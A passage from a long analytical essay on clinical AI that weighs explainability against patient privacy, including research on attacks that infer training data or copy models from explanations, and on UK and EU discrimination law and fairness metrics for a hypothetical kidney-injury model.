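Julia Amann and colleagues argued in 2020 that leaving explainability out of clinical software threatens core values of medicine, because doctors need reasons to notice when a model is wrong and patients need them to take part in decisions about their care. The experiments weaken the safety argument. The autonomy argument doesn't depend on accuracy, but a patient choosing whether to stop a drug mainly needs to know the risks and alternatives, which her doctor can explain without SHAP values.

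Two years later, Amann and a larger group set out objections to their own position in *To explain or not to explain?*. Clinicians may care more about whether a source is trustworthy than about how it works, and they may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause.

The philosopher Alex London took the opposite position in 2019. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and still don't fully understand how lithium works, but trials showed that both drugs help. In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued similarly that current methods can't reliably explain an individual AI decision, and that thorough testing, including on patients from other hospitals, is a more direct way to make models safe. They still thought explanations could help developers find faults.

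The comparison with drugs has limits. Aspirin is the same substance in every hospital and doesn't change over time. A model can be updated, and it can pass every test and then fail when a laboratory changes its results format. Good average results also don't show whether a doctor should believe a particular score for a particular patient.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* argues that human experts often give reasons that don't match how they reached a judgement, and that we rely on them anyway. It cites a study in which radiologists found lung lesions 4.7 points more accurately with heatmaps than with a prediction alone. The study shows that explanations can help in some settings, but a general duty to provide them would need evidence from many more settings.

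Testing can also show which predictions to withhold. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes an experiment with 259 clinicians treating acute respiratory failure. Hiding inaccurate predictions recovered part of the accuracy that clinicians lost when they saw them. But when the software withheld a prediction, clinicians more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment. The instructions would therefore have to explain what a withheld prediction means.

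In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions, developers should use models that people can interpret directly, rather than explaining opaque models or merely testing them. An explanation that matched a complex model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in places. She also argued that when the inputs are meaningful measurements, such as age and blood results, simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones.

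Rudin's argument is strongest for models like the kidney model and weaker for scans, where neural networks have a clearer advantage. Building the explanation into the model also doesn't guarantee better decisions. Nicolson and colleagues used a network that judges an ultrasound image by comparing parts of it with images from its training data, and those comparisons brought no clear improvement. Hummel and colleagues cite Rudin but chose a neural network for vital signs and similar measurements, and don't report how a simpler model would have performed.

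No UK or EU rule obliges a manufacturer to choose the simpler model. But because device law puts safe design ahead of warnings, a notified body or a hospital could reasonably ask how the two models compare. Suppose the logistic regression finds 60 of every 100 kidney injuries and a neural network finds 62, with the same number of false alarms. The manufacturer would struggle to justify using an opaque model to find two more injuries. If the network finds 80, insisting on the logistic regression would mean missing 20 more injuries in every 100 to have a model whose calculations doctors could check.

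## Can a model be explained without exposing the people it learned from?

Nobody can check a model's calculations without some access to the model, and the university trained the kidney model on confidential records. Those records are held in a secure research environment, whose staff release only what passes their checks. Suppose the university receives four requests. A patient in Dublin wants to know why the clinic's software put her in the twelve-week queue. Her hospital wants to know where the model fails. The Irish regulator, which is investigating a complaint, wants to examine everything. A journal's peer reviewer wants the model and the code so that she can check the results before the paper is published.

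The law supports some of these requests more strongly than others. The patient has a right to an explanation if software alone made the decision. From August 2028 the AI Act will require the manufacturer to give the hospital detailed instructions. Under Article 58 of the GDPR, the regulator can demand any personal data and other information it needs for its work. The reviewer has no legal right to any information, although she may be the most likely to spot a mistake.

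### Summaries and charts

A written summary of what the model predicts, what kinds of patients it learned from and how often it is right is usually harmless, but tables with small counts can reveal facts about individuals. If a table shows that four training patients were over 100 and all four had a kidney injury, anyone who knows that a particular centenarian was in the data learns that she had one. If next year's table lists only three, comparing the two reveals information about the patient who was removed. Staff in secure data environments know how to catch this, because ordinary research tables have the same problem.

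SHAP charts, which researchers often publish to show how much each input moved each prediction, need similar care. *Towards Explainable Federated Learning* (2026) uses a version in which every record is one dot in each input's row. With 160,000 dots in each row, nearly everyone in the kidney data would be hidden, but a patient aged 104 would be the outermost dot in the age row. The chart doesn't link a patient's dots across rows, so a neighbour who recognised her dot would learn little except that she was in the data. If the chart covered 300 people with HIV, that would reveal her diagnosis.

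Some developers summarise a neural network by fitting a simple decision tree that imitates it. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations, and report in *SoK* that such a tree can reveal more about who was in the training data than the original model does. Staff should therefore check the tree as they would any other model.

### Feature attributions

Attributions can expose the patient they describe, even if she was never in the training data. For a logistic regression, SHAP can divide up z, the total that the model converts into a probability. Each input's share is its weight times the gap between the patient's value and the reference patient's, so anyone who knows the weights can run the sum backwards:

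φᵢ = bᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), so xᵢ = rᵢ + φᵢ / bᵢ

An explanation of a model's score can reveal the patient's data. Suppose a printout shows only how much each factor added to the score: 0.6 for age, 1.2 for creatinine and 0.8 for a drug. If the model adds 0.3 for each decade of age over 50, 1.2 for raised creatinine and 0.8 for taking the drug, anyone who knows these weights can work out that the patient is 70, has raised creatinine and takes the drug. Oksuz and colleagues describe a proof of this for linear models. In another study they review, attackers sent their own data to commercial services from Google, Microsoft and IBM to learn how the attribution reports related to the inputs, then used other customers' reports to estimate their data. Hospitals should therefore store and protect an explanation like the rest of the patient's medical record.

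Whether attributions also expose the patients in the training data is less clear. Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) were the first to test this extensively, in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*. They reasoned that a model's predictions tend to be more confident on records it was trained on, so small changes to those records barely affect its output and the attributions stay small. Large, uneven attributions suggest that a record was not in the training data.

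This rule beat guessing on a dataset of Texas hospital stays with 6,170 inputs, where the model was right for 98% of its training patients but only 52% of new ones. It failed on a dataset of diabetic patients from 130 US hospitals with 127 inputs, where the model was right for 64% of training patients and 61% of new ones. The kidney model, with thirty parameters and 160,000 patients, is much more like the diabetes model. Shokri and his colleagues also found that attackers who combined attributions with predictions did no better than those who used only the more revealing of the two.

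Shokri and colleagues could not identify training data from the explanations of LIME, which imitates a model near one patient, and they conjectured that methods of this kind resist such attacks. Oksuz and colleagues describe a newer, stronger attack that uses attributions to choose which parts of an image to alter, then measures how fast the model's confidence falls. With any of seven explanation methods, including LIME, it flagged 2.2% to 3.7% of training images while wrongly flagging 0.1% of others. A version that used no explanations also beat older attacks, so the attributions account for only part of the improvement.

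Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, attacked 15 explanation methods using the attributions alone and measured up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier work. Their data were everyday photographs and traffic signs. When they trained the attack in the usual way, with members (images in the model's training set) and non-members from the same source, it caught between 0.07% and 0.52% of training images at a 0.1% false alarm rate, which is close to guessing for several methods. It became strong when they trained it on non-members from a different source, an advantage a real attacker might have if, for example, a model's training patients all came from one hospital.

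The risk of exposing people in the training data is a reason not to offer attributions for a large image model to anyone on the internet, but it gives a hospital little reason to hide them from its own doctors, who can already see the patient's notes.

### Counterfactuals

In the earlier example, the Leeds trust wrote to a patient that she scored 7%, and would have scored 20% with raised creatinine and 3% without her tablets. Anyone who can query a model can work out its weights by subtracting one score from another. The same method works on the scores in these letters, so a few dozen of them would reveal most of the model.

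The company may object to having a small model copied, but this poses little risk to the training patients, because no ordinary patient noticeably affects the model's weights. Copying a larger model is more worrying, since an attacker can query the copy as often as they like without being noticed. Oksuz and colleagues cite one study in which a copy agreed with the original 93% of the time after 1,000 queries that returned counterfactuals, and another that rebuilt decision trees exactly.

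Counterfactuals can also help an attacker infer who was in the training data. Training tends to push a record away from the point where the model's answer flips, so a larger required change suggests that the record was used in training. In the review, this attack identified 5% of members at a 1% false alarm rate on a credit dataset, but did little better than guessing in several tests on income and diabetes data. In a study of brain-wave recordings, adding counterfactuals raised an attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%. The risk varies widely between datasets, so developers would need to test their own.

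### Similar past cases

A doctor might reasonably ask to see the five past patients who most influenced a score. This kind of explanation poses the greatest risk to privacy because it consists of other people's records.

Shokri and colleagues tested it on logistic regressions trained on 2,000 of the diabetic patients. They entered each training patient's record and asked the software for the most influential training records. When it returned five, the patient's own record was among them 63% of the time. When it returned one, that record was the patient's own 33% of the time. An attacker who enters a record already has it, but learns that the person was in the training data and, when five records are returned, also receives four other patients' records. The software returned the records of every child under 10, though each training set included only about four. As the training sets grew,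 the share of exposed patients fell slowly, but their number rose.

Software can also contain real patients' data in less visible ways. SHAP needs reference values, and developers often supply a sample of training records. If the company ships that sample with the product, real records leave the secure environment. An invented reference patient, like the 50-year-old above, avoids this problem. The ultrasound network described earlier compares a scan with images from its training data, so it has to include those images to display them. Doctors who want to see similar cases could have a small library of patients who agreed to appear in it.

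### Weights and code

The release checks described earlier deal with the risk in the weights. Anyone who holds the weights can compute whatever attributions and counterfactuals they like, so there is no point in withholding these from a hospital that already has the model. Switching off explanations doesn't fully protect a model that answers queries either, because an attacker can estimate attributions from its scores.

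Carefully written training code contains little personal data. But a notebook file can keep tables the researcher printed while working, and a line of code that excludes one faulty record may identify a patient. If the team trained the model with differential privacy, it must also keep the random seed for the noise secret, because an attacker could use it to reproduce the noise and cancel it out.

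The reviewer could run the code on synthetic records, which software generates to resemble the real ones. This would show that the code works, but not that the published results are right. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) advise treating synthetic data as personal data, so the team couldn't simply email them to her.

### Explanations with privacy built in

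In theory, differential privacy solves much of this problem. If noise added during training hides each patient's contribution to the finished model, it also hides that contribution in any explanation computed only from the model. It does not protect the patient whose score the software explains, and it may change the explanations.

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, trained three kinds of network with differential privacy (ε between 0.4 and 10) to distinguish pneumonia, tuberculosis and healthy lungs on chest X-rays. Nearly all the private models were about as accurate as the same networks trained without noise. But the heatmaps explaining their diagnoses were very different from those of the non-private networks, even when both gave the same diagnosis. The average similarity between heatmaps never exceeded 0.32, where 1 means that they rank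 the pixels identically and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. Two of the five explanation methods did so badly on a simpler check that the researchers left them out.

The private heatmaps may still have been correct, because a network trained with noise may process X-rays differently, and a correct explanation of it would then look different too. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) cites stronger evidence of harm from a study across many types of model and data, in which private training severely reduced how well explanations matched the models they described.

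Results are better for models that use ordinary measurements. *Towards Explainable Federated Learning* found that even a very strict ε of 0.01 changed the explanations only slightly overall. However, it reordered the inputs in the explanation of a single prediction, which is what a patient asks about.

Allana, Fletcher and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles*, studied random forests, in which many decision trees vote, using data on income, credit, reoffending and student dropout. They explained each prediction with a list of conditions, such as "creatinine above 110". With private training, the membership test in SACRO-ML, which tries to tell whose records were used for training, did no better than guessing. Private and ordinary explanations shared between 39% and 87% of their inputs when the forest had 10 trees, and at least 88% when it had 1,000.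 Part of that increase arose because larger forests produced longer lists that named more of the inputs. The cut-off values in the conditions also shifted noticeably. Three of the four forests resisted the attack even without the noise that private training adds, so for them private training had drawbacks and added little protection.

A developer can instead alter the explanations and leave the model unchanged. Ben Hmida and colleagues capped extreme attributions, removed weak ones and added noise, or adjusted the method's settings. This cut leakage by between 46.5% and 95%, while the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. However, the researchers measured usefulness by how stable an explanation is when the input changes slightly, not by whether it gives the right reasons. They also offer no formal guarantee. *Exploiting explanations for model extraction via knowledge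 distillation* reports a similar trade-off for counterfactuals, where noise made the model harder to copy but the suggested changes were sometimes larger and less realistic.

Noise in the explanation creates a legal problem too. In the SHAP example from the previous section, the drug added 5.6 points to the patient's score and her age added 4.3. If software adds random noise of about 2 points to each figure, the explanation will rank age above the drug about one time in three, and the ranking might change if she asked again. Under the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, the hospital must explain the procedure "actually applied" to her data, and it is hard to see how a deliberately altered explanation could satisfy that. Private training is much easier to defend, because the hospital can give an unaltered explanation of the model it uses.

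### When the explanation contains other people's data

The *Dun & Bradstreet* case also dealt with explanations that would reveal somebody else's data. CK couldn't tell whether the company's account of her credit score was true, and the Vienna court's expert wanted her to see other people's scores for comparison. The court asked whether the company could show those scores only to an authority or a judge, who would check them on her behalf.

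As described earlier, the CJEU agreed that a controller must hand disputed material to the regulator or a court instead of refusing outright. It reasoned in paragraphs 67 to 76 that the right to data protection isn't absolute, so the requester's rights must be weighed against those of others. Where possible, the controller should answer in a way that doesn't infringe anyone's rights. The regulator or court weighs the interests in each case and may allow full or partial disclosure. The Austrian rule failed because a member state can't decide the result in advance.

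The judgment leaves open whether a hospital must approach the regulator as soon as it withholds something or only after the patient complains. The Vienna court also asked what the patient should receive when she can't see the material herself, and the CJEU left that to the balancing exercise. A regulator would need staff who can interpret a model, or an expert like the one in Vienna.

### Records that the hospital never held

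The ruling assumes that the controller has the disputed material. The Dublin hospital has the kidney model and its own patients' data, but it has never held the training records. Suppose its waiting list is fully automated and a patient asks for more than the standard explanation.

If she asks for the model's weights, the hospital can explain her score without disclosing them. If she insists and the company claims the weights are a trade secret, the hospital must give them to the Irish regulator if they form part of the explanation it owes her. The hospital's contract with the company should therefore allow disclosure to regulators and courts.

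A patient who asks whether the software treats other patients differently wants something close to what CK wanted. The hospital holds the scores for everyone on its waiting list, so it can give them to the regulator, which can check whether patients with the same inputs got the same result.

If a patient asks to see the training records, the ruling probably doesn't help her. She has a right to an explanation of how the software used her own data, but that doesn't include the records of 160,000 strangers. The hospital can tell her what kind of patients they were.

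A nearest-neighbour model would be harder to explain, because each score is based on the 50 most similar past patients. If the hospital had the model file, it would also have those patients' records, which the release checks should have prevented. If the model stayed in the English environment and the hospital only sent queries, the hospital would owe an explanation that it couldn't produce alone. It could request a general one from the environment, for example that 4 of the 50 patients had a kidney injury. If the patient disputed that, the Irish regulator would probably need help from the Information Commission, since it can't easily inspect a computer in England.

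A regulator's inspection of the records would put research participants at less risk than publication would. Staff of EU data protection regulators have a legal duty of professional secrecy, so an inspection adds a few readers who aren't allowed to pass the records on. But participants may have been told that only approved researchers would see their data, so notices for new studies should say that regulators and courts may see it too.

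### Four ways to answer

The simplest way to explain a model without exposing the people it learned from is to give reasons in plain language and withhold the model itself. This suits patients, but they can't verify the reasons, as CK discovered.

Auditors can do the verifying if they get more access than the public. For high-risk systems, Article 74 of the AI Act entitles market surveillance authorities to see the training and test data, remotely where appropriate. They can also demand source code if documents and tests haven't been enough. For medical devices, these powers will matter mainly from August 2028. A company that never held the training records can't give inspectors access to them, so its licence should oblige the university to let inspectors into the environment that holds them.

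Testing inside the environment would suit the journal reviewer. She could write tests for the staff to run on the held-back records, and only the totals would come out. The obstacle is mostly administrative, since reviewers are usually anonymous, while secure environments need to know who is working in them and EU permits will name the people allowed in. The journal's editor could pass her questions to the staff without naming her. Somebody also has to pay to maintain the data and software, and DARE UK advises environments to consider that cost where the model becomes a certified medical device.

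The simplest solution is to fit an interpretable model, check it and publish it. The university could print the kidney model's thirty parameters in the paper, and the reviewer could recalculate any score by hand. This works only if an interpretable model is accurate enough, and publishing it can still expose the people it learned from, as the attack on the cancer model LORIS showed.

| Who asks | Thirty-parameter kidney model | Large neural network that failed the checks for publication |
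|---|---|---|
| Patient | Reasons for her own score, and changes that would have altered it | The same, worked out by the hospital |
| Clinician | The same, with attributions and weights | Attributions inside the hospital's own system |
| Hospital | Model file, summary and test results | Model file under contract, if the law allows its release at all; summary and test results |
| Regulator or court | Weights, code and, if necessary, training records inside the environment | The same |
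| Journal reviewer | Weights, checked code and summary | Checked code and summary; tests that staff run for her |
| Public | Weights and summary | Summary only |

### Is the conflict avoidable?

Hospitals and manufacturers can argue that the conflict between explanation and privacy is mostly avoidable because the law requires reasons, which they can give without releasing a model. Neither the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment nor the AI Act's rules on instructions for hospitals require anyone to hand over a model's weights. On this view, developers who refuse to explain a model on privacy grounds usually assume, wrongly, that explaining it means publishing it.

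That is right about patients, but scientists have a stronger complaint, because a reason given to one patient can't show that a model works worse in another city, and a developer's own tests may overstate its performance. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis model sold by the software company Epic to hundreds of US hospitals. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong's team measured 0.63 and found that the model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

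Both sides can cite this example. The model was proprietary, and hospitals relied on it for years without much independent evidence. But the Michigan team exposed its flaws without publishing any weights, because they had its scores and their own patients' outcomes. Hospitals that use the kidney model could do the same, unless their contracts forbid publishing the results.

Weights matter more for finding out why a model fails. Caruana's team spotted the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma because they could read the model. Tests on past patients would not have exposed the mistake, because it would have improved the model's score. If a large network can't leave the environment, someone independent would have to go in and look for such faults.

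That person needs the records to still exist. When a permit under the European Health Data Space expires, the access body must delete the data from the secure environment within six months, though it can keep the instructions for rebuilding the dataset if the researchers ask. A hospital may use a model for longer than that. The kidney team should ask the access body to keep those instructions before its permit expires, or nobody will be able to check the model's training data if a patient complains in 2045.

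## When does a model's unequal performance break discrimination law?

Independent testing might well show that the kidney model works better for some patients than for others. It might find, for example, that the model detects 62% of kidney injuries among white patients but only 45% among Black patients. That gap alone wouldn't make the model unlawful in the UK or the EU. A hospital may use a model that puts an ethnic group at a disadvantage if doing so is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A hospital that never looked for the gap, or could have closed it at little expense, will find it hard to meet this test.

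### How a model comes to work worse for some patients

A model can perform worse for one group without anyone intending it. The kidney model learned from blood tests, and patients whose creatinine nobody checked appear in its data as having no kidney injury. If staff tested Black patients less often, the model would learn that they seldom have injuries and would score their risk too low. The records held back for evaluation contain the same error, so the model could look accurate in the university's own checks.

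Unequal access to care has a similar effect. A sudden kidney injury shows up as a rise in creatinine, so an earlier creatinine result helps the model to detect it. People who struggle to get GP appointments often have no earlier result. Training can make this worse because it reduces the average error over all patients. The model can be badly wrong about a group that makes up 3% of the records and still have a low average error.

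Developers can also choose the wrong thing for a model to predict. The best-known case is American and is described in Obermeyer and colleagues' *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), which is now mainly of historical interest. Health systems used commercial software to pick out patients who needed extra support. The software predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used that as a measure of illness. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on each Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic conditions, so the software scored Black patients as healthier than they were. Among patients who scored high enough for automatic referral, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Correcting the error would have raised the proportion of referred patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

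The software didn't use race as an input, so removing race from a model doesn't guarantee fairness. Hospitals in the UK and Ireland could make the same mistake without billing data. For example, a model that predicts who will be admitted will underestimate the needs of people who tend not to get a bed when they need one.

Sometimes the measurement itself is wrong. Pulse oximeters estimate blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, and melanin affects the light. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Equity in medical devices* (2024) reports on an independent review of oximeters, AI devices and genetic risk scores. The review warned that AI could underestimate skin cancer in people with darker skin, and made 18 recommendations (BBC, *Medical device bias needs immediate action*). It found no evidence from NHS studies that the oximeter problem had affected care, perhaps only because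 few people had looked (Med-Tech News, *Government accepts recommendations of report to tackle bias*).

In January 2026, Martin, Doidge and colleagues published better measurements in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*. They tested five oximeters that the NHS had given to people with Covid-19 to use at home, comparing 11,018 readings from 903 intensive care patients in England with blood samples. They measured skin tone with an instrument instead of relying on ethnicity. People at home were advised to seek help if their reading was 94% or lower. When patients' true oxygen level was 92% or less, the oximeters still read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of cases for patients with darker skin and 1.2% to 26.9% for patients with lighter skin, depending on the device. The study did not measure harm, and ventilated patients differ from people at home. But any model that takes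 oximeter readings as an input will inherit these errors.

The choice of product can affect whether women and men are described differently. In 2025 Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics tested language models that summarise care notes. He took the records of 617 people receiving social care in London, swapped the sex in each, and compared the summaries. Google's Gemma used words such as "disabled" and "complex" more often for men, which could make women's needs look smaller. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. A buyer who asked for this test could have avoided the problem.

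### The Equality Act in Leeds

Under the Equality Act 2010, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a characteristic such as race, sex, disability or, for adults, age. It does not require a bad motive, and good reasons are a defence only when the characteristic is age.

Unequal performance is more likely to be indirect discrimination. This happens when a trust applies the same practice to everyone, the practice puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, the claimant suffers that disadvantage too, and the trust can't show that the practice is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. For the kidney model, the practice would be relying on alerts at a 15% threshold.

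A patient doesn't have to explain why the model works worse for their group. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a skills test to be eligible for promotion. Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that the claimants didn't need to know the reason and could use statistics to show the link between the test and the disadvantage. This helps patients a lot when the model is a neural network that even its developers can't interpret. The employer could still defend itself by showing that a particular candidate failed for an unrelated reason, such as not turning up.

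The legal test compares Black patients with other patients, not with their own position before the trust bought the software. The trust would probably still argue that the model helps everybody. If doctors without it found 40% of injuries in both groups, the model has raised detection by 5 percentage points for Black patients and 22 for white patients. The trust can raise this as a justification, and it matters there because switching the model off would harm both groups. But it doesn't explain why the trust didn't ask for a better version, order extra blood tests or buy another product.

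Privacy could also be a justification. If the developer added noise to protect patients in the training data, the model may have lost more accuracy for small groups than for large ones. Protecting confidentiality is a legitimate aim, but the trust would have to show that more data or tighter access controls would not have been enough. Knolle and colleagues found that Black patients were over-represented among the records most exposed to attack, so removing the noise might improve their care but also make it easier to find out who was in the training data.

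A trust must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled patients, and must anticipate what disabled people in general will need. Muscles produce creatinine, so someone with a muscle-wasting disease can have a normal creatinine result even when their kidneys are failing. A trust that uses the kidney model could arrange for these patients to have a cystatin C test, which depends much less on muscle. The Act separately forbids treating someone unfavourably because of something arising from their disability, unless the treatment is justified.

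### Bridges and the duty to find out

NHS trusts also have a public sector equality duty under section 149 of the Act, which requires them to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The leading case about software is the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), in which Ed Bridges challenged police use of facial recognition in Cardiff. The police breached this duty because they had never tried to find out whether the software was biased, even though there was no evidence that it was.

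The arguments that failed are ones a hospital might use:

| The police's argument | Why it failed | What a hospital might argue |
|---|---|---|
| Officers checked every match before acting | The duty is about process, and people make mistakes too | A doctor reviews every alert |
| The supplier kept details of its training data secret | A public authority can't delegate its duty | The company won't share its results by ethnic group |
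| This was only a trial | The duty applies before and during a trial | The model is only on one ward |
| An officer's figures showed no bias | Nobody knew the sex or ethnicity of people who passed without an alert | Alerts are spread evenly across ethnic groups |

The last row is the most useful for clinical models. The officer had counted 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. He saw no bias, although 82% of the alerts for women were false, against 66% for men. The court didn't decide whether he was right. It pointed out that the alerts can't show bias without information about everybody the cameras scanned, which the police had deleted to protect privacy. A hospital has less excuse for not checking for bias, because it knows which patients got no alert and which of them later had a kidney injury.

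The public sector equality duty requires only reasonable steps and doesn't dictate the decision that follows. A trust could discover the performance gap, consider it properly and keep using the model, though it might then lose an indirect discrimination claim. Patients can enforce the duty only by judicial review, which doesn't normally bring compensation; Ed Bridges, for example, won a declaration.

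The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Public sector equality duty and bias in algorithms* (2020), a government blog post, accepted that the ruling probably had significant implications for algorithms across the public sector. Maxwell and Tomlinson's *Proving algorithmic discrimination* (2020) places the ruling alongside decisions in Canada and the Netherlands, as part of a wider trend of making governments test their algorithms instead of leaving the public to do it. The duty doesn't apply to private companies unless they exercise public functions, so it doesn't bind the kidney model's manufacturer. Trusts should therefore require test results by subgroup in the contract.

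### EU law and its gaps

In Dublin the strongest protection concerns ethnicity. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), known as the Race Equality Directive, covers public and private healthcare. Its definition of indirect discrimination is close to the British one and includes practices that "would put" an ethnic group at a disadvantage, so nobody has to be injured first. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) concludes that auditors can assess discrimination before a system causes harm. In a 2015 case about an electricity company that hung meters out of reach in a mainly Roma district, the CJEU held that the directive does not require the disadvantage to be especially serious.

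A 2004 EU directive on goods and services protects against sex discrimination. It applies to services as the EU treaties define them, which normally means services that somebody pays for, so it may not cover free public care, although its recitals treat healthcare as covered. Under recital 12, differences in care that result from physical differences between men and women aren't discrimination, because their situations aren't comparable.

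No equivalent directive covers age or disability in healthcare, as the existing rules on both apply to employment. The European Commission proposed extending them to healthcare in 2008, but the proposal needs every member state to agree and the Council has never adopted it. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights does prohibit discrimination on any ground "such as" sex, race, disability or age. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, reads the list as closed, though "such as" suggests that it isn't. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. In a dispute with a hospital, a patient would mostly use it to interpret other legislation.

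Irish law fills much of the gap, because the Equal Status Acts cover age, disability and membership of the Traveller community. But the Acts make an exception for people treated differently "solely in the exercise of a clinical judgment" about diagnosis or treatment. A doctor who considers a model's score and decides for herself could probably rely on this exception. It is much less clear that a hospital could do so when software sorts a waiting list and nobody checks the result. The Race Equality Directive has no such exception, so Irish courts should read the Irish one narrowly in cases about ethnicity.

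EU and UK law are both weak on discrimination based on a combination of characteristics. Suppose the kidney model finds only 48% of injuries in women over 75, but does nearly as well for women as a group and older people as a group as it does for patients overall. In *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016), the CJEU refused to recognise discrimination based on two grounds together where neither ground was enough alone. Meding treats the status of intersectional discrimination in EU law as still open. The Equality Act has a provision on combined direct discrimination, but successive governments have not brought it into force.

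Poverty is a larger omission, because the EU directives don't protect people on the basis of financial status (*Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law*, 2025). A model might perform poorly for patients from poor areas because their records contain little data, and those patients would have a claim only if the practice also disadvantaged a protected group.

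### Fairness under the GDPR and data quality under the AI Act

The GDPR protects some of these patients because its fairness principle in Article 5(1)(a) doesn't depend on a list of characteristics. The ICO's guidance describes fairness as using data in ways people would reasonably expect, without unjustified adverse effects on them. Under Recital 71, organisations that profile people should also correct inaccuracies and prevent discriminatory effects. A regulator can investigate on its own initiative and demand the evidence, which a patient cannot do. However, neither the guidance nor the recital specifies how large a performance gap a hospital may tolerate.

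From August 2028 the kidney model's provider will also have to comply with Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers data quality. Several of its requirements closely match the causes of unequal performance. The provider must set out its assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", which would have forced the American developer to defend using cost as a measure of illness. It must also identify gaps in the data, check the data for bias that could affect health or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against that bias. The data must be "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the hospital will use the model, and take account of the place where it will be used. A model trained entirely in English hospitals might fail this test in Dublin if its training data included very few Travellers.

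The reference to fundamental rights brings in age and disability through the Charter, although the directives leave them out. The next section covers a separate provision on when a provider may process ethnicity data for these checks.

But Article 10 mostly regulates data, and even perfectly representative data can produce a poor model. Oximeter readings for darker skin will still be too high even if the training records include every ethnic group in the right proportions. The article also sets no maximum gap in performance between groups and doesn't give patients a right to compensation. Under Article 77, equality bodies can obtain the documents that the AI Act requires, but only for Annex III uses, so the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission couldn't use that power for the kidney model.

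### Why a model can't be fair in every sense

A hospital that wants to check for fairness has to choose a measure, and the obvious measures conflict. Take two groups of 1,000 people, where 10% of the first group and 20% of the second have a disease. A model finds 70% of the cases in each group, and half of its alerts are right in each group:

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 200 |
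| Cases the model finds | 70 | 140 |
| Alerts | 140 | 280 |
| False alarms | 70 | 140 |
| Healthy people | 900 | 800 |
| Healthy people who get a false alarm | 7.8% | 17.5% |

The model treats the two groups equally on two measures and very unequally on another. The developer didn't make a mistake, because the false alarm rate follows from the other numbers. If p is the share of people with the disease, TPR the share of cases found and PPV the share of alerts that are right, then the model finds TPR × p cases per person, and each case it finds comes with (1 − PPV) / PPV false alarms. Dividing by the healthy share, 1 − p, gives:

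FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

This is 7.8% for the first group (0.111 × 1 × 0.7) and 17.5% for the second (0.25 × 1 × 0.7). When p differs between groups, at least one of the other quantities must also differ, unless the model finds no cases or raises no false alarms.

Suppose the developer requires a false alarm rate of 7.8% in both groups. If half the alerts must still be right, the model can find only 31% of cases in the second group, so it would miss 78 more people with the disease. If it must still find 70% of cases, then 69% of its alerts in that group have to be right. The developer would need a more accurate model for the second group, and an alert would be more likely to be right for a patient in that group than for one in the first.

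Meding warns that developers can choose whichever measure makes their system look fair. EU law doesn't prescribe a measure, and *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* notes that the choice is left to providers, standards bodies and the interpretation of discrimination law. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) adds that a court may find that a system discriminates even if it passes a fairness metric, or may accept a disadvantage as justified even if the system fails one.

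A court would probably look at the performance measure that matches the harm. If a patient lost her kidneys because no alert appeared, the court would compare the share of injuries the model misses in each group. If a patient was taken off a useful drug because of a false alarm, it would compare false alarm rates. If a doctor relied on a risk score of 7% for older women whose actual risk was 20%, it would ask whether a given score corresponds to the same actual risk in each group, which statisticians call calibration.

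In the example, a healthy person in the second group could show that she was more than twice as likely to get a false alarm as a healthy person in the first. The hospital would have a good defence, because the disease is twice as common in her group and fewer false alarms would mean more missed cases. That defence would be weaker if the higher disease rate merely reflected who got tested.

Oximeters raise the same conflict. Martin and colleagues found that patients with darker skin had fewer false alarms but more missed cases. A supplier could truthfully advertise fewer false alarms for Black patients, but a court would be unlikely to accept that this makes up for missing more cases of dangerously low oxygen.

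### Ethnicity and sex as inputs

Kidney function itself provides the best example of when a model should take account of who the patient is. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from creatinine, age and sex. A widely used formula from 2009, called CKD-EPI, is:

eGFR = 141 × min(S/κ, 1)^α × max(S/κ, 1)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

S is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre. κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men, and α is −0.329 for women and −0.411 for men. A result that stays below 60 for three months indicates chronic kidney disease. For three 60-year-olds with the same creatinine level, 1.4 (124 in the units British laboratories use), it gives:

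| Patient | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Woman, without the ethnicity multiplier | 41 |
| Man, without the ethnicity multiplier | 54 |
| Man, with the ethnicity multiplier | 63 |

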